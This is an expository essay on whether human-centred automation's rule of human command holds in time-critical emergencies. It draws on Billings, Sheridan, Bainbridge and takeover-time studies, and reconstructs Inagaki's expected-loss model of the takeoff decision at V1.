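# Human-centred automation and the requirement of human control at all times: where it fails in time-critical emergencies

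## What human-centred automation requires, and how strictly it can be read

Human-centred automation is a design philosophy for machines that work alongside a human operator, such as an airliner's autopilot. It emerged in aviation around 1990, and its first rule is that the human operator must be in command.

The rule usually causes no trouble, but it can in emergencies that develop faster than people can respond. A pilot whose engine fails just after takeoff, or a reactor operator whose plant is losing coolant, may need more time to notice the problem and respond than the situation allows, while a machine could respond at once. If being in command means that the human must approve every action, the machine has to wait until it is too late to act. Whether human-centred automation requires such approval depends on how it is interpreted, and people have interpreted it in several ways.

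### The accidents behind the principles

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines human-centred automation as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". This definition excludes a fully robotic system, because no human has a critical role in it once it is running.

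He was writing while cockpits were changing fast. Navigators and radio operators had already gone, and the new "glass cockpit", which replaced dials with computer screens, helped airlines drop the flight engineer too, leaving two pilots. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of lessons from the glass cockpit, describes the pilot's role moving from direct control to monitoring and supervision. Computers on the new Airbus A320 also stopped the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank angle and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Another new airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, reconfigured its own subsystems after certain failures. Billings quotes the manufacturer's chief of MD-11 operations on the strategy: if you know what you want the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it".

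American accident rates were level or falling, and ground proximity warnings had sharply cut the number of crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into terrain. But Billings worried about a new class of accident associated with the interaction between automation and its operators. At Detroit in 1987, a Northwest crew took off without extending the flaps and slats, the warning that should have alerted them did not sound, and 154 people died. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it countered the uneven thrust with the wing controls alone while the aircraft slowed. When the captain switched it off, the 747 rolled over and dived to 9,500 feet before he could recover. American investigators blamed his failure to monitor the instruments, and noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

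The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, had complained that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot, and Billings set out to provide one.

### In command, involved and informed

Billings set out human-centred automation as a premise, an axiom and a set of corollaries. The premise is that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to fulfil it. The axiom is that the human operator must therefore be in command. The corollaries describe what command requires in practice. The operator must be involved, which means having an active role, though that role can consist of managing machines rather than steering. To be involved, the operator must be informed. The operator must also be able to monitor the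 automation, and the automation must be predictable, because nobody can spot a malfunction without knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Billings adds that the automation must monitor the operator, because people also fail, and that each must know what the other is trying to do. His 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, kept this scheme and applied it to air traffic controllers as well as pilots.

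The corollaries are a large part of what the principle requires. The captain of the China Airlines 747 was legally in command throughout, but he had become too remote from what the autopilot was doing to use his authority.

Billings's second argument for the axiom does not depend on legal duties. Automation fails, digital devices fail in ways that nobody predicts, and somebody has to be there to detect the failure, correct it and carry on. This is a good reason to keep a capable human in the cockpit, but a weaker one for making the human decide when the machine is working properly and the human is too slow.

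David Woods of Ohio State University, who helped review Billings's report in draft, had reached a similar requirement from outside aviation. In a 1989 chapter on automation in other industries, he discussed the human locus of control, the requirement that control over the system rest with the person. The concern behind it came largely from early expert systems, programs that asked the user for readings and then gave a diagnosis. In a study that Woods published with Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett in 1987, technicians used one of these programs to find faults in a piece of equipment. The designers had treated the technicians as mere data gatherers, but the program repeatedly met situations it could not handle, and the technicians had to use their own knowledge and initiative to get past them. The study is decent evidence that the person should direct a long diagnosis, but extending that conclusion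 to an emergency that lasts a few seconds needs a further argument.

### What Billings says about emergencies

Billings writes that designers must use automation where tasks are too complicated to simplify, or so time-critical that humans may be unable to perform them effectively. He nowhere says that a human must control everything at every moment.

Billings's own history of the cockpit includes a clear case in automatic propeller feathering. When a propeller engine fails at low speed just after takeoff, the windmilling propeller drags one side of the aircraft back, and some of the military types that airlines bought after the Second World War were extremely hard to fly in that condition. The autofeathering device sensed the loss of thrust and quickly turned the blades edge-on to the air. Pilots armed it beforehand, and it then acted without further approval or advance warning. Billings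 says that such a device removes some of the pilot's authority, and he records that several accidents followed when it shut down working engines. He also says it gave vital help when it worked, and he does not call for its removal.

Under Billings's guideline on subordination, automation should never assume command except in situations defined in advance. In 1991 the systems that warned of terrain, other traffic and wind shear could only advise the pilot. Billings expected that they would later be able to act independently, and he left open how many more such exceptions the industry should permit.

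When he writes about dire emergencies, he worries mostly about the opposite problem, a machine that gets in the way of a pilot who knows what to do. He cites a crew who had to bank 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several pilots who pulled harder than the legal load limits and brought their aircraft home damaged. A limit that could not be overridden would have prevented those pilots from exceeding the load limits. So he advises that designers should not, "without truly compelling reasons", take away the pilot's authority to exceed normal limits, and he favours limits that yield to extra force on the controls, as the MD-11's did. But he cautions that such emergencies are so rare that it is difficult to find empirical support for either philosophy.

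The override guideline helps a pilot who needs to stop the machine from interfering, but not one who has not yet noticed that anything is wrong. For the second pilot, Billings offers the sentence about time-critical tasks and the exception for situations defined in advance. He favours the human operator, but this is a presumption that can be overcome. Where designers must compromise, he wants them to err on the side of keeping the operator in the loop, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to bypass the operator.

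### The strict reading and three weaker ones

Read strictly, human-centred automation requires the human to hold final authority at all times. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, rejected this reading in 1995, and much of the later argument starts from his work. The strict reading has the advantage that everybody knows who is in charge and no designer has to guess in advance which emergencies deserve an exception.

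A weaker reading requires human command only over goals. The human says what the system should achieve, and the machine chooses and carries out the steps, roughly as happens when a pilot tells an autopilot to capture and follow a route. Another reading allows the machine to start something unasked as long as the human can override it. Yaw dampers, which suppress a swept-wing jet's tendency to swing from side to side, run all the time without instructions, but pilots can disable them on older aircraft, and Billings remarks that one could argue the pilots therefore consent to them. A third reading allows the human to delegate authority in advance for a defined situation, as pilots do when they arm the autofeathering system.

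In the example of an engine failure after takeoff, the strict reading requires the device to wait for the pilot to order the propeller feathered. All three weaker readings can let it act first, but each has a weakness. If the human controls the automation by setting its goals, those goals can change in an emergency faster than anyone can restate them. A right to override is of little use if the action is irreversible or is over before a person can react. Delegation in advance covers only what somebody foresaw, and a pilot who arms the same switch before every takeoff may not be making much of a decision. Billings recognised a version of this last problem. He liked the idea of automation that asks for consent at each stage of a flight, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep the consent from becoming perfunctory.

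Delegation in advance fits his text best. He also wanted overrides wherever practicable, so he probably held a mixture of the weaker readings.

### Oxymoron or common sense

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT and another of Billings's reviewers, was less sure that the term had a definite meaning. In *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) asked whether it was an oxymoron or common sense, and wrote that the idea was fashionable but that few people understood precisely what it meant. In the common-sense arrangement, designers keep a human in the system to monitor and supervise the automation and to step in when it fails, but it had become evident that people may do these jobs badly.

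The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American report on air traffic control, repeats Sheridan's complaint in almost the same words and distinguishes eighteen meanings of "human-centred automation". Some are modest, such as keeping the operator informed or making the job more satisfying. Others are about power, such as keeping the human in the control loop or as the final authority. Another is the old engineering idea of giving each task to whichever party does it better. According to the report, these aims sound harmless but often conflict. An operator who receives all the relevant information cannot find the piece that matters, and an operator with an easy job gets drowsy.

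In fast emergencies, the conflict that matters most is between keeping final authority with a human and giving the task to whichever party, human or machine, does it better. The National Research Council says that people may feel more comfortable knowing a human is ultimately in charge, but that humans are not known for their reliability, and that pulling the plug may take more time than the process allows. It concludes that the right final authority is likely to depend on context, and gives the example of the nuclear industry, where standard practice became to automate any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event while the operator watches without intervening. Calling automation "human-centred" doesn't settle whether such actions should be automated, because this practice fits the second sense of the term but not the first.

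### Ten levels, four stages and the disputed sixth level

Authority is the power to decide on and carry out an action, including the power to override the other party. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one had the authority to change it. A pilot who cannot override a limit still answers for the flight, even though, as Billings points out, the designers have taken over ultimate command. Rudisill likewise observes that, in automation generally, choices designers made long before the flight can take effect without the crew's consent, even in an emergency.

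Human and machine share control when both act on the same function at the same time. On the A320, for example, the pilot moves the stick and the computers modify that input before it reaches the control surfaces. Human and machine trade control when a function passes entirely from one to the other, as when the autopilot disconnects and the pilot flies by hand. Trading requires someone or something to decide when the handover happens, and on the strict reading the human always makes that decision.

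Engineers commonly use a ten-step scale to measure how much a machine does alone. Sheridan developed the scale, first with William Verplank in 1978 for undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version that the National Research Council prints, and adds a right-hand column showing what follows from each level if the human does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
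|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
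| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program selects that | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The computer acts |

A single machine can operate at several of these levels at once. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 2000 that a task has four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it) and that designers can automate each to a different degree. The collision avoidance system on airliners, for example, tracks nearby aircraft and works out which are threats without help from the crew. It then recommends a manoeuvre, which is level 4 for the decision, and the pilot flies it by hand, which is level 1 for the action. Few people object to heavy automation of the first two stages on the grounds that humans must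 be in command, so the dispute is about deciding and acting.

Inagaki places the boundary of human final authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the machine does only what the human has approved, while from level 6 it can act without approval. The National Research Council reads Billings less strictly, saying that his principles would seem to rule out complete autonomy, at levels 9 and 10, for complex cognitive functions. The two readings therefore differ on levels 6 to 8. Level 6 is the hardest to classify because the human still has a veto.

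Level 6 is acceptable if command means a right to override, because the human learns what the machine is about to do and can stop it. Billings describes a similar arrangement, which he calls management by exception, as ordinary practice. A flight management computer flies the whole programmed route unless the pilot objects.

A veto is useful only if the pilot has enough time to use it. A level 6 system proceeds if the pilot says nothing, whether the pilot agrees, is still reading the display, or has passed out. This hardly matters on a long cruise, where a pilot who objects has plenty of time to say so. But in an emergency of a few seconds, a veto period long enough for the pilot to judge the situation may use up the time in which the action could still work, and one short enough to leave that time may be too short for any pilot to use.

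## Why human responses come too late: detection, diagnosis, decision and action

An operator who meets an emergency has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. These steps match the four stages of a task that designers can automate separately, and each takes time. The response works only if detection, diagnosis, decision and action together fit into the time available, $T$, which runs from the first detectable sign of the abnormality to the last moment at which a countermeasure can still work:

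$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{diagnosis}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{action}} \le T$$

For a driver who has to brake, the action interval ends when the brakes start to slow the car, and $T$ already allows for the distance the car then needs to stop. People can overlap the steps, for example by lifting a foot off the accelerator before they know why the car ahead is slowing, but the whole response still has to fit within $T$.

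A machine has to meet the same condition, and is usually quicker, though not instant. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. They assumed that the system would brake normally for one second before recognising that normal braking was not enough.

All four intervals vary in length. A driver may see brake lights at once on one trip and be looking at the radio on the next. It is therefore more important to know how often the response takes longer than $T$ than whether the average response does. The average is especially misleading because response times are skewed, since a distracted person can respond far more slowly than usual but nobody can respond much faster. The delays also tend to occur together, as a drowsy driver who notices late will probably decide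 late as well.

In an experiment that Körber and colleagues published in 2016, older drivers in heavy simulated traffic took an average of 3.41 s to take control back from an automated car, with a standard deviation of 1.39 s, according to figures collected in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). If those times follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards longer times, a 5 s allowance would be too short for about 12% of such drivers, even though it is well above the average. A 7 s allowance would be too short for about 2%.

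### A car at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when an obstacle appears 70 m ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ is the deceleration. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the second term comes to 48 m whoever is braking, so only the delay differs.

Consider a car travelling at about 100 km/h when an obstacle appears 70 m ahead. If an automatic system brakes after a delay of 0.2 s, the car covers less than 6 m before braking and stops in about 54 m. If a driver brakes after 1.5 s, the car covers 42 m first and needs about 90 m in all. With only 28 m left for braking, it hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h.

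The car can stop in time only if the driver or the automation begins braking within the first 22 m, so $T$ is just under 0.8 s. In their simulation, Inagaki and colleagues assumed that even a vigilant driver takes 1.5 s on average, a relaxed driver with moderate trust in the automation 2 s, and one with complete faith in it 3 s. At 2 s the car hits the obstacle at about 84 km/h. At 3 s it hits at the full 100 km/h, because the driver reaches the obstacle before touching the brake.

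The machine's advantage depends on the distance to the obstacle. Beyond 90 m, the driver with the 1.5 s delay also stops in time, so waiting for that driver does not cause a collision. Below 54 m, neither can avoid a collision by braking, though the impact is slower when the machine brakes. Between those distances, only the machine stops in time, so a rule requiring the driver to approve the braking first would cause an avoidable crash.

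The calculation assumes that the obstacle is real and that the brakes reach full force at once. It also ignores steering, which might save a driver who can no longer stop in time.

### How much time different emergencies allow

In *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, Inagaki (2006) compared the warnings that pilots and drivers receive. The table lists his figures and also includes an engine failure on the runway, for which he gives no time in seconds.

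| Emergency | Warning time | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain ahead of an airliner | A caution 40 to 60 s before the conflict and a warning 20 to 30 s before it | Professional pilot |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | An advisory 15 to 35 s before closest approach, which the pilot should follow within 5 s | Professional pilot |
| Engine failure during the takeoff roll | Whatever remains before the takeoff decision speed, after which it is too late to stop safely on the runway | Professional pilot |
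| Vehicle ahead of a car | A few seconds at most | Private driver |

The time available for a response is shorter than the warning time because the manoeuvre itself takes time. A pilot with 15 to 35 s until closest approach should respond within 5 s, because the aircraft needs time to climb or descend clear of the other. In the braking example, the car was 2.5 s from the obstacle and had to start braking within 0.8 s to stop before reaching it.

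Inagaki explains the differences between forms of transport by the quality of the operators and how little time an emergency leaves them. Airline pilots train thoroughly and continually, whereas private drivers may have an incomplete or wrong idea of how their car's systems work. A rule that the human must be in command is easiest to defend when the operator is well trained and has plenty of time, as a pilot does with a terrain warning, and hardest to defend for a driver who has neither. Inagaki concludes that principles developed for aviation do not transfer straightforwardly to cars.

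This is persuasive, but the form of transport is only a rough guide. An airliner's crew is just as well trained on the runway as when approaching a mountain, but on the runway it may have almost no time to respond. Inagaki accepts this and argues that even a pilot cannot always be in command during a takeoff. Training can shorten diagnosis and decision, especially if the crew has practised that exact emergency, but it can't make a person respond instantly. So the variables are more useful for classifying particular emergencies than whole industries.

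People can also fail to respond when they have plenty of time. In September 2005, a 41,507-ton container ship hit a 19-ton fishing boat off Hokkaido and capsized it. According to a press report that Inagaki cites, a collision alarm had sounded, but the navigator and the lookout failed to take the necessary measures.

A Japanese accident research institute examined 359 head-on and rear-end car collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. Another 42.6% had only braked, 5.6% had only steered, and 13.9% had done both. A faster or stronger brake pedal would not have helped the drivers who did neither. Since the sample contains only crashes, it doesn't show how often drivers in general fail to respond.

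### What makes each step slower

Emergencies are rare, and automation means that operators deal with even fewer of them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined the consequences, mainly for chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Her argument is based on other people's studies rather than her own experiments, but it explains delays at all four steps.

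Detection suffers first. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm stops working. Making the operator write down readings doesn't solve this problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

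Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for its effects until it no longer can, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747.

A crew may also miss a problem because they think they have told the machine to do something else. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilot wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had not selected the right mode, so the computer treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended much more steeply than the crew intended, and they did not notice until the last second.

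Diagnosis takes longer when the operator has not been controlling the system. A person who runs a process by hand builds up a picture of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system does not have it, and if they must act quickly, they have to act on minimal information.

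On a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A330 noticed that something was wrong but could not diagnose it in time. They engaged the autopilot six seconds after takeoff, and two seconds later they cut the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. The autopilot had already set its climb for two working engines, at about 6,000 feet per minute. On one engine the aircraft could climb at only about 2,000, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the original rate. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose had reached 31.6 degrees and it was too late to recover. Researchers call this an automation surprise, meaning that the operator does not understand what the automation is doing, why, or what it will do next.

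An alarm can speed up detection but still leave the operator unsure whether to believe it. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives the example of a man driving fast on a dark night whose car warns him of an obstacle. He looks and sees nothing. The warning may be false, or the car's sensors may have detected something he cannot see, and he loses time deciding which.

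Early ground proximity warning systems sometimes gave false alarms, and pilots had no effective way to check them. Some crews who flew into terrain had disregarded a correct warning to pull up. An analysis of such crashes between 1987 and 1996 attributed a combined 38% to late warnings and improper pilot responses. Newer equipment displays the terrain in colours that show its height relative to the aircraft, so pilots can see why a warning has sounded and may anticipate it. Inagaki thinks this helps them understand the danger but may not fully prevent late responses, since the pilot still has to make the manoeuvre.

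Bainbridge points out that operators are also slow to retrieve knowledge they rarely use. This delays both diagnosis and decision. More alarms do not necessarily help, because many flashing red lights will confuse the operator. She also says that operators react more slowly and less smoothly when they follow advice about exactly what to do than when they can work out the sequence of actions themselves.

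The last step, action, is slower because manual skills fade without practice. An experienced process operator brings the plant smoothly to its new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may work like an inexperienced operator, waiting to see the effect of each adjustment before making the next. Yet emergencies call for unusual actions, so they require more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because their operators seldom have to intervene.

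Bainbridge would assign emergencies to people or automation according to how quickly they develop. She thinks manual shutdown is usable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. But some failures, including some in a pressurised-water reactor, develop within a few seconds, and the plant's earlier behaviour gives even an attentive operator no useful warning. For these, she says that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

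### When an expected alert does not come

Inagaki and colleagues tested what happens when people come to depend on an alert. Twenty students used a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control for slow or congested traffic. The system could handle gentle slowing by the car ahead, but the student had to brake as well when that car braked hard. Each student did 17 trials of about three minutes.

The first three trials had no alert, so the students had to judge for themselves when to take over. In trials 4 to 10, an alert sounded immediately whenever the car ahead braked hard. In trial 11, the car ahead braked hard but no alert sounded.

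| Situation | Mean time before braking |
|---|---|
| No alert system (trial 3) | 1.62 s |
| Alert works (trial 10) | 1.29 s |
| Expected alert does not sound (trial 11) | 2.63 s |

The students responded about a third of a second sooner when the alert worked and a full second later when it failed. At 100 km/h, a car travels 73 m in 2.63 s, so the driver in the braking example would have reached the obstacle without braking. The students' comments suggest that they responded late because they had come to rely on the alerts. Before the failure, 15 of the 27 comments that the researchers collected showed this reliance. Afterwards only 6 of 28 did, while 20 suggested that the students were judging the traffic for themselves and using the alert as confirmation.

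The increased vigilance did not seem to last. Half the students had a second missed alert in trial 12 and braked after 1.73 s on average, close to their time without any alert system. But the students' ratings of their trust in the alerts recovered soon after the alerts worked again. Inagaki and colleagues took this as a reason to provide a technological backup, since designers cannot rely on an occasional failure to keep drivers attentive.

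The slower braking is statistically significant, but the experiment does not show precisely how large the effect is. The ten students who later missed a second alert took 3.25 s to brake at the first miss, so the other ten took only about 2.0 s. The researchers had treated both groups identically until then, so this difference of more than a second must be due to chance or to differences between the students. Some of the improvement from trial 3 to trial 10 may also be due to practice, because no group went without alerts for the whole experiment. But practice can't explain why the students became slower in trial 11.

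*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which participants used imperfect software to detect conflicts between aircraft and had to step in when it missed one. When participants' trust rose above their own usual level, they responded more slowly to the next miss, but only if they were generally at least as trusting as average. Workload had no effect, and for people who were generally less tired than average, a rise in fatigue was followed by better performance. So overwork and fatigue do not fully explain delays, and giving operators less to do may not make them faster.

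### How long drivers take to resume control

The largest set of response-time measurements comes from automated cars. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control within a limited time. Researchers usually measure the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. This includes detection, diagnosis, decision and the start of the action, but not the rest of the manoeuvre.

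Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked participants to do. In one study, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 s. The longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where the standard deviation was 9.3 s. Takeover times generally varied more in conditions with longer means, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

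Drivers also take longer to take over when they are given more time. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, experiments that gave drivers 3, 4, 6 and 7 s had mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s, or about 40% to 50% of the time available. A long takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry and used the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A quick takeover is not necessarily safe, because in several studies drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

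Some conditions changed takeover time by enough to matter in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and found that holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 s. Drivers were about 1 s faster the second time they took over than the first. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to consider other road users, but a review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, associates heavier traffic with shorter times.

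These averages cannot establish how much time is safe, as Zhang and colleagues warn, because collisions depend on the rare, very slow responses. Some drivers did not respond at all, and the researchers left them out of the averages. Laboratory experiments may also never include a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, since this might happen only once in many thousands of trips.

The delay is also uncertain because only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car rather than a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculate an average delay of only 1.14 s from a separate collection of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers. Drivers might respond faster when the danger is real, but the two collections involve different drivers and situations, so the gap does not show that simulators exaggerate the delay.

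A typical simulator study differs greatly from an ordinary journey. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, the automated car travels at 100 km/h while the driver does a memory task, and the takeover request comes 7 s before a collision. At the braking rate in the earlier example, the driver would have to start braking within about 5.3 s to stop in time. Under the same lognormal assumption, about one in ten of the older drivers in Körber's experiment would miss that limit, though some might still steer around the obstacle.

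The Delft drivers had been briefed on the system's limits, and the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. A commuter might get the first request of the year after reading for half an hour.

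## The takeoff model: when expected loss favours the machine

A machine with a faulty sensor may respond immediately to an emergency that does not exist, when a slower human might have seen that nothing was wrong. The decision about who should have authority should therefore take into account how often each makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do, as well as how fast each responds.

Inagaki (1995) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, which analysed large systems controlled by a computer under human supervision. He allowed for operators who distrust the computer's warnings or misunderstand what the system is doing, and for changes in the process while the operator decides. He concluded that it is "not wise to stick to" the human locus of control, and that the allocation between human and computer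 should change with the situation, especially where safety is at stake. Although his title refers to responsibility, he reallocates something closer to authority, since a computer cannot be held responsible for an accident.

Inagaki (稲垣, 1998), in *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す？* ("What does human-centred automation aim for?"), compared a machine that carries out orders and gives advice but never acts without permission with one that can also act unasked under certain conditions. He thought that neither was better in every situation, but that human-centred automation as people usually understand it rules out the second. This restriction limits how good a design engineers can find.

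The strict reading works like a constraint in an optimisation problem. Removing a constraint never makes the best available solution worse, so proving that flexible authority does at least as well as permanent human authority would mean little. Inagaki had to find situations in which it does better. His essay names three especially urgent cases in aviation: escaping wind shear at low altitude, responding to a ground proximity warning, and deciding whether to continue a takeoff when something goes wrong near the last moment for stopping. He modelled the takeoff in detail.

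### V1 and the one or two seconds before it

An airliner accelerating for takeoff eventually reaches a speed at which it cannot stop on the remaining runway. To abort the takeoff, the pilot must take the first action to stop by the takeoff decision speed, V1. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the conditions, the length of runway it has used and whether it can safely lift off with one engine failed.

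If an engine fails below V1, the rule is that the pilot rejects the takeoff, which Inagaki calls No Go. If it fails at V1 or above, the pilot continues the takeoff (Go) and then makes an emergency landing. A pilot who starts to brake above V1 risks running off the end of the runway (an overrun).

The rule is much harder to apply than to learn. According to Inagaki, pilots have one or two seconds to notice the engine failure alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. In an invented but plausible example, an aircraft travelling at 72 m/s (about 140 knots) can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 864 m to stop. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds while the remaining engine still accelerates the aircraft at 1 m/s², it needs about 1,060 m. With 950 m of runway left, the aircraft stops in time if the pilot acts at once, but the two-second delay sends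 it off the end at about 90 km/h.

The pilot may also have good reason to hesitate. The sensor sometimes gives false alerts, and a burst tyre, a bird strike or an engine fire can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. In his 2000 paper on the takeoff decision, Inagaki wrote that inappropriate rejections led to overrun accidents every year, and that people had discussed preventing them by automating the decision.

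### What goes into the calculation

Inagaki compares decision-makers by their expected loss after an engine failure alert. Expected loss is calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. His summaries of the model give its assumptions and results but not its formulas, so those below are a reconstruction. They reproduce every ordering he reports.

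Let $p$ be the probability that the engine has really failed, given that the alert has sounded. The pilot may judge the alert correct, judge it false, or hesitate between the two. The probabilities of these judgements depend on whether the engine has in fact failed:

| | Judges the alert correct | Judges it false | Hesitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine has failed | $c$ | $f$ | $h$ |
| Engine is working | $c'$ | $f'$ | $h'$ |

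Each row adds up to 1. Without the last column, the table is the standard scheme of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections that psychologists use to study detection. Inagaki added hesitation because a pilot with only a second to decide may not reach a judgement.

A pilot who hesitates still has to act because the aircraft keeps rolling. The pilot then assumes either that the engine has failed, which Inagaki calls the trustful policy (TP), or that it is working, which is the distrustful policy (DP). The automated system (AS) treats every alert as correct and follows the rule, so it aborts if it can start to do so by V1 and otherwise continues.

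There are three kinds of loss:

- $A$ is the cost of an unnecessary abort, when the engine was working.
- $G$ is the cost of taking off with a failed engine, dumping fuel to get down to the maximum landing weight and making an emergency landing.
- $O$ is the cost of an overrun, and is larger than $G$.

The reconstruction also needs $q$, the probability that a pilot who believes the engine has failed will try to stop even though it is too late. Inagaki explains that this mistake can happen because the display in a modern cockpit shows "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. The pilot has to work out which applies, and sometimes gets it wrong.

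### Four moments at which the alert can sound

Inagaki divides the takeoff roll into four phases according to when the alert sounds. In Phase 1, the aircraft is still far below V1, and a pilot who wrongly continues has time to correct the mistake. The aircraft accelerates too slowly or pulls to one side, the pilot realises that the alert was correct, and there is still enough runway to stop. The only loss left is that of an unnecessary abort:

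$$L_{AS} = (1-p)A$$
$$L_{TP} = (1-p)(c'+h')A$$
$$L_{DP} = (1-p)c'A$$

The machine aborts after every false alert. The trustful pilot continues the takeoff if they recognise the alert as false, and the distrustful pilot also continues if they hesitate. Hence $L_{DP} \le L_{TP} \le L_{AS}$, and the pilot should have authority despite being slower and sometimes mistaken.

In Phase 2, the aircraft is near V1, and the pilot can stop in time only by acting without hesitation. The machine still aborts in time, so its loss is the same as before. A pilot who wrongly dismisses a correct alert no longer gets another chance and has to take off on the remaining engine. A distrustful pilot who hesitates over a correct alert has to do the same:

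$$L_{DP} = p(f+h)G + (1-p)c'A$$

A trustful pilot who hesitates and then decides that the engine has failed may start to brake too late. This adds the risk of an overrun:

$$L_{TP} = L_{DP} + q\,[\,ph(O-G) + (1-p)h'O\,]$$

If an overrun is worse than an emergency landing, the term in brackets cannot be negative, so $L_{DP} \le L_{TP}$. The machine may do better or worse than either pilot, depending on how its unnecessary aborts compare with their mistakes.

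Phase 3 is a narrow interval just before V1 in which no human can react in time but the machine still can. The machine's loss remains $(1-p)A$. A pilot can now only continue or make a late abort:

$$L_{DP} = pG + q\,[\,pc(O-G) + (1-p)c'O\,]$$
$$L_{TP} = pG + q\,[\,p(c+h)(O-G) + (1-p)(c'+h')O\,]$$

Again $L_{DP} \le L_{TP}$, but the machine's expected loss has no fixed rank relative to these two. The machine avoids all overruns, but it makes a hard stop after every false alert, when a pilot who continued would have had a normal flight.

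In Phase 4, the alert sounds so close to V1 that even the machine cannot begin to stop in time. The pilots' losses are the same as in Phase 3, because nothing has changed for them. But the machine now continues the takeoff, and its loss becomes

$$L_{AS} = pG$$

When the machine has authority, the expected loss is that of flying with a failed engine, which nobody can now avoid. Leaving authority with the pilots adds the risk of a late abort, so $L_{AS} \le L_{DP} \le L_{TP}$. To minimise expected loss, authority should pass to the machine.

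Here the machine uses its emergency authority to continue the takeoff and prevent the pilot from stopping, not to brake, as people tend to imagine. Continuing is the right choice whether or not the engine has failed, so the machine doesn't need to determine which is the case. The pilot's better judgement about false alerts, which made the difference far below V1, therefore doesn't improve the decision here.

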